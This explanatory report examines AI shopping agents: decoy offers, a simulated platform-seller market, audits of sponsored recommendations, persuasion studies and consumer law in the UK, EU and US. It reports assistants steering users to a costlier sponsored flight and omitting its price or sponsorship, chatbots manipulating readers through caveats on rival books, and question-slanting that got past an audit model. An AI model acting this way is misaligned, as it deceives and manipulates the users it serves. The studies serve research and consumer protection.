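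Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which language models bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the level of demand. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest.

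The researchers deliberately left out the protections that companies put around procurement agents, including approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off. A simple profit check would have caught the loss-making contracts, but it wouldn't catch an agent that pays somewhat too much because of a high opening price, since the purchase could still be profitable.

### A decoy test for procurement agents

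None of these experiments gives an AI buyer two bids and then adds an inferior third. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues asked OpenAI models to choose between suppliers. In one question, a new supplier offered an 80% chance of adding $4,000 to profit, and the current one offered $3,000 for certain. This tests attitudes to risk, and it includes no decoy because there are only two suppliers. The recruiter experiment is still the nearest direct evidence.

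Researchers could turn the town's tender into a proper test. They would first ask an agent to choose between A at $100 and B at $125, with the quality scores and the lowest-price formula in its instructions. They would then add the $140 bid with a quality score of 90. Because that bid cannot change the scores of A and B, a switch from A to B would have to come from the agent rather than the formula. The researchers would also need to vary the order of the bids.

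Adding the $50 bid would instead test the agent's arithmetic, because an agent that applied the formula correctly should then switch to B. If the town didn't want a worthless offer to decide its contract, it would have to change the formula, since a better agent would apply the same formula more accurately.

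## What happens when platforms and sellers both shape the menu

The experiments so far change one feature of a menu and keep the rest fixed. In a market, the platform and the sellers all change the menu at once, and each keeps the changes that earn it more money. Affonso (2026) simulated such a market in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, and buyers lost 37% of their surplus when the platform and the sellers both learned. Ranking caused most of the loss and decoys caused almost none, but that result depends heavily on numbers that Affonso chose, because the simulation contains no language model.

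### Six sellers and a formula

The six sellers offer products with quality scores from 0.20 to 0.90, at prices from 0.32 to 0.49. A buyer's surplus is quality minus price, which is 0.41 for the best product and negative for the two worst. Each seller decides how much to bid for prominence and how aggressively to rewrite its description. The platform decides how much bids count in the ranking, who gets a badge and whether to use a decoy.

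A formula stands in for the shopping agent. It gives each product a score of

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses,

and a logit model turns the scores into probabilities of purchase. Affonso based the bonuses on published studies, including ACES.

| What the product has | Bonus |
|---|---|
| First place in the list | 1.30 |
| Second or third place | 0.90 |
| Last place | 0.15 |
| A badge | 1.20 |
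| A "Sponsored" label | −0.35 |
| The most aggressive description | 0.77 to 1.50, depending on position |
| A decoy | 0.40 |

When the platform uses a decoy, the formula adds 0.40 to the highest bidder's score instead of adding an extra offer. The simulation therefore assumes that decoys work and tests only whether using them would hurt buyers.

The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each estimates what every available action earns and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. The results below are averages over the last 8,000 of the 20,000 purchases in each of 100 runs.

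| Who learns | Buyer's average surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the platform ranks by quality and sellers don't embellish | 0.303 | – |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two separate effects added up, buyers would lose 17.4%. Affonso calls the larger joint loss "vertical tacit collusion", because the platform and the sellers never communicate but both profit from the same weaknesses in the agent.

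Buyers gained when only the sellers learned. Affonso attributes this to better sellers earning more per sale, so they can afford to invest more in their descriptions. But rewriting costs nothing in the simulation's profit formula. A simpler explanation is that a rewritten description gets a larger bonus near the top of the list, where a ranking by quality puts the best product. If all six sellers rewrite as aggressively as they can, the formula raises the best product's share from 61% to 71% and the surplus to about 0.34, close to the simulated result.

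The platform-only result is harder to interpret. Under the published formula, the platform earns money only from bids. Sellers in this condition never bid, so the platform earns nothing under any setting and has no reason to choose a harmful one over a harmless one. The 27% loss therefore can't be the result of a platform pursuing profit, and the 17.4% benchmark for the joint loss depends on the 27% figure.

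### Ranking by payment

To find out when sellers' efforts become harmful, Affonso fixed the weight of bids in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. With a weight of 0.67 or less, their learning raised the buyers' surplus by 7–9%. With a weight of 1, which removed quality from the ranking, their learning reduced the surplus by 69.2%. Affonso concludes that any quality signal in the ranking appears to be enough to protect buyers.

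That conclusion is too strong. Affonso tested no weight between 0.67 and 1. Even at 0.67, raising a bid by one step adds about 0.33 to a product's ranking score, while the difference between the best and worst quality adds only 0.23. The worst seller could therefore overtake the best by bidding one step more. The good result probably depends on sellers bidding similar amounts, so that quality decides the ranking. When the platform could choose the weight, it chose about 0.7 on average, and buyers still lost 37%.

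The platform gained only 0.027 per purchase, while buyers lost 0.112 and the sellers as a group lost 0.070. Each seller bids because its rivals might, and the bids reduce every seller's profit. Part of the net loss comes from the model's assumption that the platform receives only half of what the winning seller pays and nobody receives the other half.

When the platform took a 10% commission on sales, the buyers' loss fell from 37.1% to 14.3%. Affonso attributes this to sellers having less money to bid with. Another possible reason is that better products cost more in this market, so a platform on commission earns more by selling them. Affonso notes that real platforms typically charge 10–30%, which suggests that a 37% loss is too high an estimate for most of them, even if the rest of the model is right.

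### Why position did harm and decoys did not

Affonso also ran the simulation with every combination of the four kinds of bonus switched on or off. The table shows some of the results when both sides learn. A negative loss is a gain for buyers.

| Bonuses in the agent's formula | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5% |
| Decoy only | −0.7% |
| Description only | −10.3% |
| Badge only | 22.1% |
| Position only | 29.4% |
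| Position and decoy | 29.0% |
| Everything except position | 13.6% |
| Everything except the decoy | 37.5% |
| Everything | 37.1% |

Position alone caused a loss of 29.4%, while the decoy alone caused none and made no clear difference when added to the other bonuses. In the table, removing the position bonuses cuts the loss by about 63%, to 13.6%. This suggests that fixing position bias would remove less of the harm than the nearly 80% Affonso claims.

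The decoy is weak partly because its bonus is less than a third of the bonus for first place. In a choice between two otherwise equal products, a bonus of 0.40 raises the target's share from 50% to 60%, which is close to the average gain among the business students in the 1982 study. But matching GPT-4's 38-point gain with a more expensive target would require a bonus of about 2, again starting from 50%.

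The other reason is that quality barely affects this agent's choices. The best and worst products differ by 0.53 in buyer surplus (value minus price), but by only 0.05 in the agent's score. Without bonuses, the agent chooses almost at random, and buyers get a surplus of about 0.14 under the formula. The agent does well in the fair market only because the platform ranks the best product first and gives it the badge. Ranking by payment removes that help, and the loss counts as harm in the simulation. When the decoy is the only bonus, it raises one seller's share from about 17% to 23%, but buyers were already doing badly because the agent had no help from the platform to lose.

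Oddly, buyers get more when everyone exploits the biased agent (0.191) than they would from the same agent without its biases (0.14). Affonso ran the unbiased version to check that the biases cause the harm, and the loss disappeared. But that loss is relative to a market in which the unbiased agent was already choosing badly. Removing the biases would help these buyers only if the agent also took quality into account.

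Real agents give quality far more weight than Affonso's formula does. In the formula, a product outside the top three would need 6 extra points of quality to make up for its position, but the six sellers' scores span only 0.7 points. In the ACES store, a rating higher by about a quarter of a star or less was enough to offset the advantage of the top row, and most models in the hotel audit hardly favoured any position. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the buyers' loss fell to 15.7%.

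The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much buyers would lose or whether decoys matter. It is more useful for understanding incentives. A platform that notices sellers will pay for the first place on a list has a reason to sell it, even if the platform doesn't know that an agent favours the first product.

### An accurate shortlist and a worse purchase

Unlike Affonso, who assumes that the AI makes the mistakes, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) assume in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that the AI judges every product correctly and that people make the mistakes. Their mathematical model has three sellers with a premium, a middle and a basic product. A platform hosts two of the sellers and takes a commission on their sales, while the third sells elsewhere.

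Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products. With an AI assistant, each shopper sees the two of all three products that are best for her and chooses between them. An AI agent picks the best product itself, and the shopper only approves the purchase. When people compare two products themselves, salience distorts their choice. They give full weight to whichever of price and quality differs more in proportion, and less weight to the other.

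Suppose a platform hosts a premium and a basic coffee machine, and an assistant then gives shoppers access to a middle one. The sellers of the first two cut their prices in response. For one shopper, price stands out in both comparisons, so she counts each dollar of quality as 60 cents. A machine's apparent gain to her is then 0.6 times what it is worth to her, minus its price.

| Machine | Worth to her | Price before | Apparent gain before | Price with the assistant | Apparent gain with the assistant |
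|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $200 | $100 | $20 | $95 | $25 |
| Middle | $150 | not shown | – | $62 | $28 |
| Basic | $60 | $25 | $11 | $22 | not shown |

Before the assistant arrived, she bought the premium machine and gained $100, the difference between its worth and its price. At the new prices, her real gain would be $105 from the premium machine, $88 from the middle one and $38 from the third. The assistant correctly lists the premium and middle machines, but the middle one looks better to her, so she buys it. She ends up $12 worse off than before, although the premium machine is still on the list and now costs less.

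She would not have made this mistake with the basic machine, because the $75 she would save is less than the $84 at which she counts the $140 of lost quality. She makes it with the middle machine because she counts the $50 of lost quality as only $30, which is less than the $33 she saves.

The prices in this example are invented, but Guo and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen at the prices profit-seeking sellers would set. They call this an "alignment paradox". Shoppers as a group can still gain, because prices fall and some people find a product that suits them better.

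The shopper values quality at 60 cents on the dollar in both comparisons, so her ranking of the machines doesn't depend on which ones she sees, and her mistake is not a decoy effect. She would have bought the middle machine at $62 whenever anyone offered it. An assistant that predicted this could help her by listing the basic machine as the second option, but it would then have to hide the second-best offer from her.

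An agent facing the same prices would buy the premium machine, because Guo and colleagues assume that it knows exactly how much each shopper values quality, compares all three products without bias and ignores the platform's commission. They also assume that the shopper's final approval is undistorted. The agents in the earlier experiments meet few of these conditions, so the model describes how an ideal agent would affect a market and is not evidence that people should delegate to a current one.

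Even an ideal agent can raise prices, because it gives quality its full weight. Shoppers who undervalue quality force sellers to compete harder on price. In the market without AI, both prices are proportional to the weight shoppers give quality, so a weight of 0.6 makes them 40% lower than they would be with unbiased shoppers.

Without AI, the platform does best by hosting the premium and basic products, because a wide gap in quality keeps their sellers from undercutting each other. With AI, shoppers can reach all three sellers anyway, so the platform prefers to host the two products that bring in the most commission, the premium and middle ones. In the cases that Guo and colleagues could solve, the platform also earns at least as much from offering an agent as from offering an assistant. But this arrangement can leave both the platform and its shoppers worse off than before AI.

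In the model, the platform never tells the AI which products to favour. A real platform could do so in one sentence.

### Assistants with a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model had to recommend one of two flights from New York to Mumbai. The flights were broadly similar, but one airline was a sponsor and charged almost twice as much. A sentence in the site's instructions, which customers would not see, asked the model to favour sponsors but did not require it to.

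Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer customers, on average to 64% of those with well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeons, compared with 49% of poorer customers. Reasoning before answering raised the rate for richer customers by about 17 percentage points and had no clear overall effect for poorer ones. Richer customers can more easily afford the sponsored flight, but they get nothing extra for its higher price.

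It is less clear that the models were pursuing the site's profit. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told them that the site would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. They seem to have been complying with the site owner's request more than weighing how much the site would earn. Telling them to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

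In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they omitted its price in 21% of cases on average and its sponsorship in 65%.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the first test on ten open models and two of the original OpenAI models. The sponsored flight received 46.9% of the open models' recommendations and 53.0% of the OpenAI models'. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the shares fell to 1.0% and zero. The models could evidently tell which flight was the better deal once they had to compare the two. Maier and colleagues also found three errors in their own software that had each shifted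 a result by tens of percentage points, so small differences between models in such tests deserve little weight.

### Whether people follow the advice

A biased recommendation does not harm a customer who ignores it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

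The last column of the table shows the average detection score across readers. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
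| Chatbot tries to persuade the reader | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When people talked to an assistant, putting the sponsored books first made little difference to their share, but persuasive writing by the assistant about each book more than doubled it. For Affonso's simulated agent, position is the strongest influence. The warning and labels reduced the sponsored share by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. This result is relevant to any law that relies on disclosure.

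The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by adding caveats to rival books or describing them flatly. They also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book. The caveats and flat descriptions were more closely associated with the choice of a sponsored book than any form of praise was. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. These tactics made existing options look worse, whereas a decoy adds a worse option to the menu.

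After choosing, readers could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But about two thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to their chosen book, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most of them can't have cared much which book they picked, so they were easy to sway. Someone choosing a $1,300 flight would probably be harder to persuade.

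The e-book study also can't show how much a sponsor's influence harms buyers, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the others on average. Wu and colleagues' sponsored flights were plainly worse value, but no real customers decided whether to book them.

Companies that provide assistants have some reason not to sell recommendations, because doing so risks losing the trust that makes the recommendations valuable. When readers in the study learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page, a drop that could be chance. The risk to providers is small while so few people notice the practice.

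### Steering through the question

A provider could try to protect users by hiding sponsorship information from the part of the system that picks the product. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows how a sponsor could get around this through the questions an assistant asks. Assistants often ask what the user cares about before recommending anything, and the choice of question can favour one product.

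Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound, a second pair is more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. An assistant sponsored to promote the second pair asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about sound, and slightly more about comfort than battery life, truthfully answers "comfort". A recommender with no information about the sponsor then picks the second pair.

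Li tested this on 40 invented cases with simulated users, using GPT-6 Sol to write the questions. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from selling one product, but that it should stay helpful, changed none of the choices. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's raised that product's share from 40% to 70%. The cases all follow one simple template, so this increase is not a good estimate of the effect in real shops. An audit that only checks whether recommendations fit users' answers could miss this kind of steering. Another model checked 20 of the steered conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, even though five of the recommendations left the simulated user clearly worse off.

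## What consumer law says when the buyer is an agent

An assistant that slants its questions to favour a sponsor's product may already be breaking UK consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces that law, set out its view of AI agents on 9 March 2026 in a guide for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, and a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*.

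### What the UK regulator expects

Under the guide, a business is as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The CMA expects the business to train the agent to respect customers' legal rights, test it before release, have people check its decisions, and fix problems quickly. A business that buys an agent without checking that the supplier has trained it properly may be breaking the law.

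One of the guide's examples is close to a shopping agent. A deal-comparison service uses an agent that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the service to tell customers how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. The results must also be accurate and match the request, which could help a customer whose agent was influenced by a decoy. If the customer asks for the cheapest pump that will arrive within two weeks, and an extra offer leads the agent to recommend a $120 pump over a $100 one that also qualifies, the service has given a wrong answer, whatever the cause.

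The research paper covers motives in more detail. The CMA warns in it that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. Steering that harms consumers' economic interests is "likely to be unlawful". A case study of a personal shopping agent lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the legal risks.

The CMA's guide is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but businesses must still follow the law it explains. A business that breaks that law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to investigate, order redress and impose these fines without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

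Both documents deal with businesses whose agents mislead customers. Neither discusses a seller that influences somebody else's agent, which is what a decoy does.

Meta launched its consumer agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. In LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, says that Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. Meta now has to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). UK law already implies that standard in most contracts for services. The terms still warn that Muse may be inaccurate or may not complete an action as intended, so a user who ends up with the wrong pump would probably have to show that Meta was careless as well as that Muse made a mistake. The claim would be weaker if the user had approved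 the order.

Credit card protection is also unsettled. Under a rule known as Section 75, a UK credit card company shares the seller's liability for most purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. According to Media Drum World, the consumer group Which? says nobody yet knows whether the rule covers purchases made through an AI platform.

### Three offers under three legal systems

The workshop owner in the earlier examples is a business buyer and gets much narrower protection than a consumer. Suppose instead that an agent is buying a pump for somebody's garden and sees the same offers: A ($100, 10 days), B ($120, 5 days) and C ($130, 6 days). B's seller has posted C to make B look better.

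UK and EU law apply nearly the same tests, because the UK's rules come from the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). Both ban a list of practices in all circumstances. Any other practice is unlawful only if it is misleading, aggressive or below the standard of an honest professional, and is also likely to change what the average consumer decides.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

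**A genuine but inferior offer.** If the seller has C in stock and will deliver it on the stated terms, C is very probably lawful in all three systems. Under EU law, accurate information can still be misleading if it deceives people (Legal 500, *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), but the buyer of the pump has no false belief about any of the three offers. C is also hard to call unprofessional, because shops have always stocked some poor-value goods.

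Injury would be hard to show in a US unfairness case. If avoiding a day of waiting is worth $4 to the buyer, A and B are equally good, and a decoy that shifts the choice to B causes no loss. If avoiding a day is worth only $1, the buyer loses $15. The FTC can add up small losses across many people, but it would first have to find out how many of B's buyers would have been better off with A.

The seller would have a weaker defense if it posted C under another company's name, because that could mislead buyers about who is selling. A regulator would still have to show that this was likely to affect what they bought.

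Suppose the seller has no pump to deliver at C's price. The list of banned practices in the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* includes inviting people to buy a product at a stated price while concealing good reasons to think the seller can't supply a reasonable quantity at that price. The UK has the same rule. Nobody has to show that the listing changed anyone's choice, so the seller is in breach as soon as it lists C.

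The better-known rules against bait and switch fit decoys less well. The EU version covers a seller who advertises one product in order to promote another, then refuses to show the first, take orders for it or deliver it within a reasonable time. A successful decoy gets almost no orders, so its seller may never have to refuse one. The FTC's guides define bait advertising as an "alluring but insincere offer", but a decoy is meant to be unattractive. The FTC could still treat an unavailable decoy as plain deception, because a listing implies that the product is available.

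These rules depend mainly on whether the seller can and will supply C, not on why it listed C. A seller who would ship the pump but hopes that nobody orders it has made a genuine offer. An outsider could find it hard to prove that an offer isn't genuine. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that consumers often can't prove unfair practices online because they don't know how the algorithms work or how firms use data. A regulator can test for a phantom offer more simply by ordering the pump. The nearest equivalent to a phantom offer in contract bidding is the cover bid, which competition law prohibits.

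A seller can write a truthful phrase to sway an agent, such as the sentence about a printed serial number that swayed GPT-4o. A person would give that sentence little weight. It is true and deceives nobody, so on an ordinary reading it is lawful in all three legal systems. So is an accurate claim that a product is the seller's best-selling model, although GPT-4o would pay extra for such a product. Truthful listing text can also put rival products at a disadvantage.

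Some text reaches only the agent, such as instructions that a merchant hides on a product page. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, concludes that EU rules on unfair practices may apply to such text, depending on whether an agent's decision counts as the consumer's own.

### The average consumer and the average agent

EU and UK law use the standard of an average consumer, whom the directive describes as "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Before the European Commission proposed new rules in November 2026, lobby groups disagreed about whether this description still fits real consumers. The European consumer organisation BEUC called for a new definition in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), arguing that online businesses have far more information and bargaining power than their customers. The technology industry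 association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that a new definition would create vague standards and upset settled law.

The Commission kept the average consumer standard. According to Legal 500, its proposal also protects people whose personal circumstances make them vulnerable, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen their vulnerability.

The law professor Christoph Busch argues that consumer law needs adapting to work when machines carry out the purchase (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). His point is more relevant here than the argument about whether people are as careful as the law assumes, which doesn't settle what to do when no person reads the listing.

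A court could ask whether the phrase would have swayed an average person. The serial number would then be lawful even if it determined every sale. Or the court could treat the agent's choice as the consumer's decision and ask whether the phrase changed it. The second test is closer to what happened, but it requires an average agent, and the experiments suggest that there isn't one. The same scarcity notice made GPT-4o more likely to choose an offer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely. A seller could hardly know whether a true sentence was legal if that depended on predicting how every model would react to it, and predicting again after every update.

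EU law offers a possible compromise between these readings. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts judge it by the average member of that group, and the FTC takes a similar approach. A seller who recognises a particular agent and shows it special text is arguably targeting the people who use that agent. A court could then ask how that agent tends to respond, while still judging ordinary listings by the human standard. The agent-specific test would cover the tailored promotions that Sabbah and Acar recommend to marketers. No court seems to have tested this argument.

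The American unfairness test may fit agents better than the deception test, because it doesn't require anyone to have been misled. A buyer who never sees the listing can't easily avoid its influence. The seller would answer that the buyer could have told the agent to give more weight to price, or used a different agent.

Lists of prohibited practices avoid much of this difficulty, because nobody has to imagine an average consumer or agent to decide whether a seller offered a pump it could not supply. But a list covers only the practices legislators have thought of, and the current EU list does not include truthful text written for software.

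### The EU's proposed rules for agents

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission adopted a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* describes it as part of the most significant upgrade of EU consumer law in over 20 years. As of December, the European Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a text, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

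Article 26 of the proposal covers companies that give consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only some kinds (such as those above a set price), or let the agent buy without asking. The consumer could change this choice at any time.

A separate rule applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen full autonomy. According to William Fry, an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions or sponsored placements would have to stop and ask each time it had a conflict.

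Suppose the provider earns a commission from B's seller and nothing from A's. Before buying B, the agent would have to disclose the conflict of interest and give basic information such as B's price and the seller's name. As lawyers describe the rule, the agent would not have to add that A was $20 cheaper. The buyer would know there was reason to be suspicious but might be unable to tell whether the suspicion was justified.

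The law firm Bristows, cited in CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, asks whether, under the current wording, a commission that falls due only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" a contract. If not, much of the affiliate business could escape that part of the rule. Bristows also asks whether a shop's own agent always has a conflict of interest when it recommends the shop's products. If so, the agent could never buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

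Article 10 would prohibit dark patterns, which are online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU law already has several such rules. William Fry lists the 2005 directive itself; Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which stops online platforms from designing interfaces that impair free and informed decisions; and the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But Article 25 does not apply to practices that the directive covers, which include most selling to consumers, and overpaying by $20 for a pump is very unlikely to count as significant harm under the AI Act.

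Article 10 refers to how an interface is organised as well as what it states, so a regulator might use it against a platform that deliberately places poor offers beside the product it wants to sell. The regulator would have to show a material distortion, and decoys in real shops seem to move people's choices only slightly. Agents may respond much more strongly, but Bristows considers it unclear whether the ban covers interfaces designed to influence agents instead of people.

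Article 27 could make this gap more important. When a consumer's agent deals with a seller's automated system, the seller could supply the legally required information in machine-readable form, and the consumer would get a readable confirmation after the purchase. If the agent handles the whole purchase, the consumer might not read about the pump until after it has shipped.

If a practice harmed consumers in at least two thirds of member states, together having two thirds of the EU's population, the Commission could investigate it directly and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Article 34 would let courts and authorities order a trader to disclose how it designed an online practice. This disclosure might help show why a platform put C next to B.

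The US appears to have no comparable federal rule for shopping agents, so the FTC would have to rely on its general powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models and when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful output. The order covers the output models give users and does not address the information sellers give models.

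### Who owes what to the buyer

The table separates the duties of three kinds of company under UK and EU law. One company can have all three sets of duties, as when an online marketplace sells its own products and offers its own agent.

| Company | Main duties now | What the EU proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Describe products truthfully and be able to supply them | A right to recover money from business partners whose conduct contributed to a breach |
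| Platform | Disclose paid placement and the main factors behind its ranking | A broader ban on manipulative interfaces |
| Agent provider | Give accurate results and disclose limits, ranking and links with suppliers | A choice of autonomy levels, with disclosure and confirmation of conflicts |

EU lawmakers wrote the ranking duty for search results, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. A list of four pumps in a chatbot's answer therefore probably counts as a ranking. An agent that just buys one pump shows the user no ranking to explain, although it may have relied on one.

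A marketplace can tell shoppers in its terms that sellers pay for higher positions, yet send an agent the results in that order without the explanation. If the agent then favours the first product, the marketplace may have met its duty to disclose, while the agent's provider may have failed in its own duty.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several companies contribute to one purchase. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), UK regulators acknowledge this in a joint report on consumers and AI, and some of those they consulted asked for traceable logs of what agents do. A useful log would have to record the rejected offers and their order as well as the purchase. Otherwise nobody could check whether a decoy had influenced the choice.

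Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the same regulators, in a letter to ministers dated 16 November 2026, said they expect firms to assess product changes against the law after launch. Lawyers mostly have new features in mind, such as access to a user's inbox, but a new version of one Gemini model was enough to shift sales among products in the ACES store. A provider that reassesses its agent only when it adds a feature would miss that kind of change.

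The EU proposal would leave national law to decide who bears the loss when an agent simply misunderstands its instructions. William Fry points out that the answer could differ across 27 legal systems.

### Should an agent owe its user loyalty?

A duty of loyalty obliges one party to put another's interests ahead of its own. A human agent who owes this duty can't secretly take a commission from the other side, and needs the client's informed consent to act despite a conflict of interest. Software is not a legal person and can't owe a duty, so the obligation would fall on the company that provides it. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab jointly run Loyal Agents, a project on the legal terms, technical standards and tests that would make such a duty practical.

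The argument for loyalty starts with the fact that users can't supervise an agent as they could a shop assistant, because they usually learn about the chosen offer and not the rejected ones. Disclosure is a weak substitute, since the "Sponsored" labels and warning did little to help readers in the e-book experiment. The provider, however, writes the agent's instructions and knows who pays it. Busch, whose work the Commission cites in its impact assessment, says the proposed disclosure rule should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents", according to CIOtrends.

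William Fry goes further and calls that rule a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. The rule seems weaker than that, because a loyal buyer would look for the best pump for the client, but a provider under Article 26 could propose the sponsored pump every time, as long as it disclosed the payment and the user confirmed.

Courts may not fill the gap by themselves. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders did not owe those customers undivided loyalty, because the dealers were plainly also pursuing their own interest in selling a car. It did find one borrower's credit agreement unfair, partly because the commission was very large and had not been properly disclosed to him. A shop's own assistant looks much like the car dealer, but a court might expect more of an independent agent that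 advertises itself as working for the user.

DIGITALEUROPE opposes new duties, arguing that current law already deals with manipulative design, false urgency and misleading advertising. This is largely right for sponsored recommendations, at least in principle. A provider that hides a supplier's payment is probably misleading its users under current law, and the CMA needs no new law to act against it. The argument is weaker for sellers who influence an independent agent with accurate text, because it is uncertain whether that breaks any rule.

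Competition might also make providers more careful. Lewis Silkin cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. In another survey, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Providers who want people to hand over their purchases therefore have good reason to avoid errors. But users can't respond to mistakes they don't notice, and a pump that works and arrives on time looks like a good purchase even if a decoy led the agent to choose one that cost $20 more. Competition can reduce errors like this only if somebody tests agents and publishes the results.

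Independent agents also need access to the shops. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction. In the summer of 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated it. William Fry reports that the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the main US anti-hacking law. This makes it harder for a shop to treat a customer's agent as an intruder, but neither the ruling nor the EU proposal would require the shop to let the agent in. A shop could therefore block independent agents by technical means and leave its customers with its own assistant, which chooses only from the offers the shop wants to show.

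Loyalty would do little about decoys. Nobody had paid the models in the hiring and headphone experiments to choose as they did, and a loyal agent can still be swayed by how options are presented. The obligation in Meta's UK terms to use reasonable skill and care is more relevant. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what a competent provider would know and check, and the CMA already expects businesses to test their agents before release. Few providers could have been expected to test for decoys when the only evidence came from a handful of experiments on older models, but that excuse will weaken because adding an inferior third offer to a test menu takes almost no effort.

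## Ways to make the choice depend less on the menu

A provider that finds a decoy effect in its agent needs a way to remove it. Warning models about decoys and telling them to ignore list position have both worked poorly, so it seems safer to control what the model reads. The workshop owner's agent could buy the pump in five steps:

1. Before looking at offers, it settles with the owner what matters, how much each thing is worth and when to buy nothing.
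2. It puts all the offers in one format, with full prices and no sales text, and looks up missing facts.
3. Ordinary software, not the model, deletes each offer that another offer beats.
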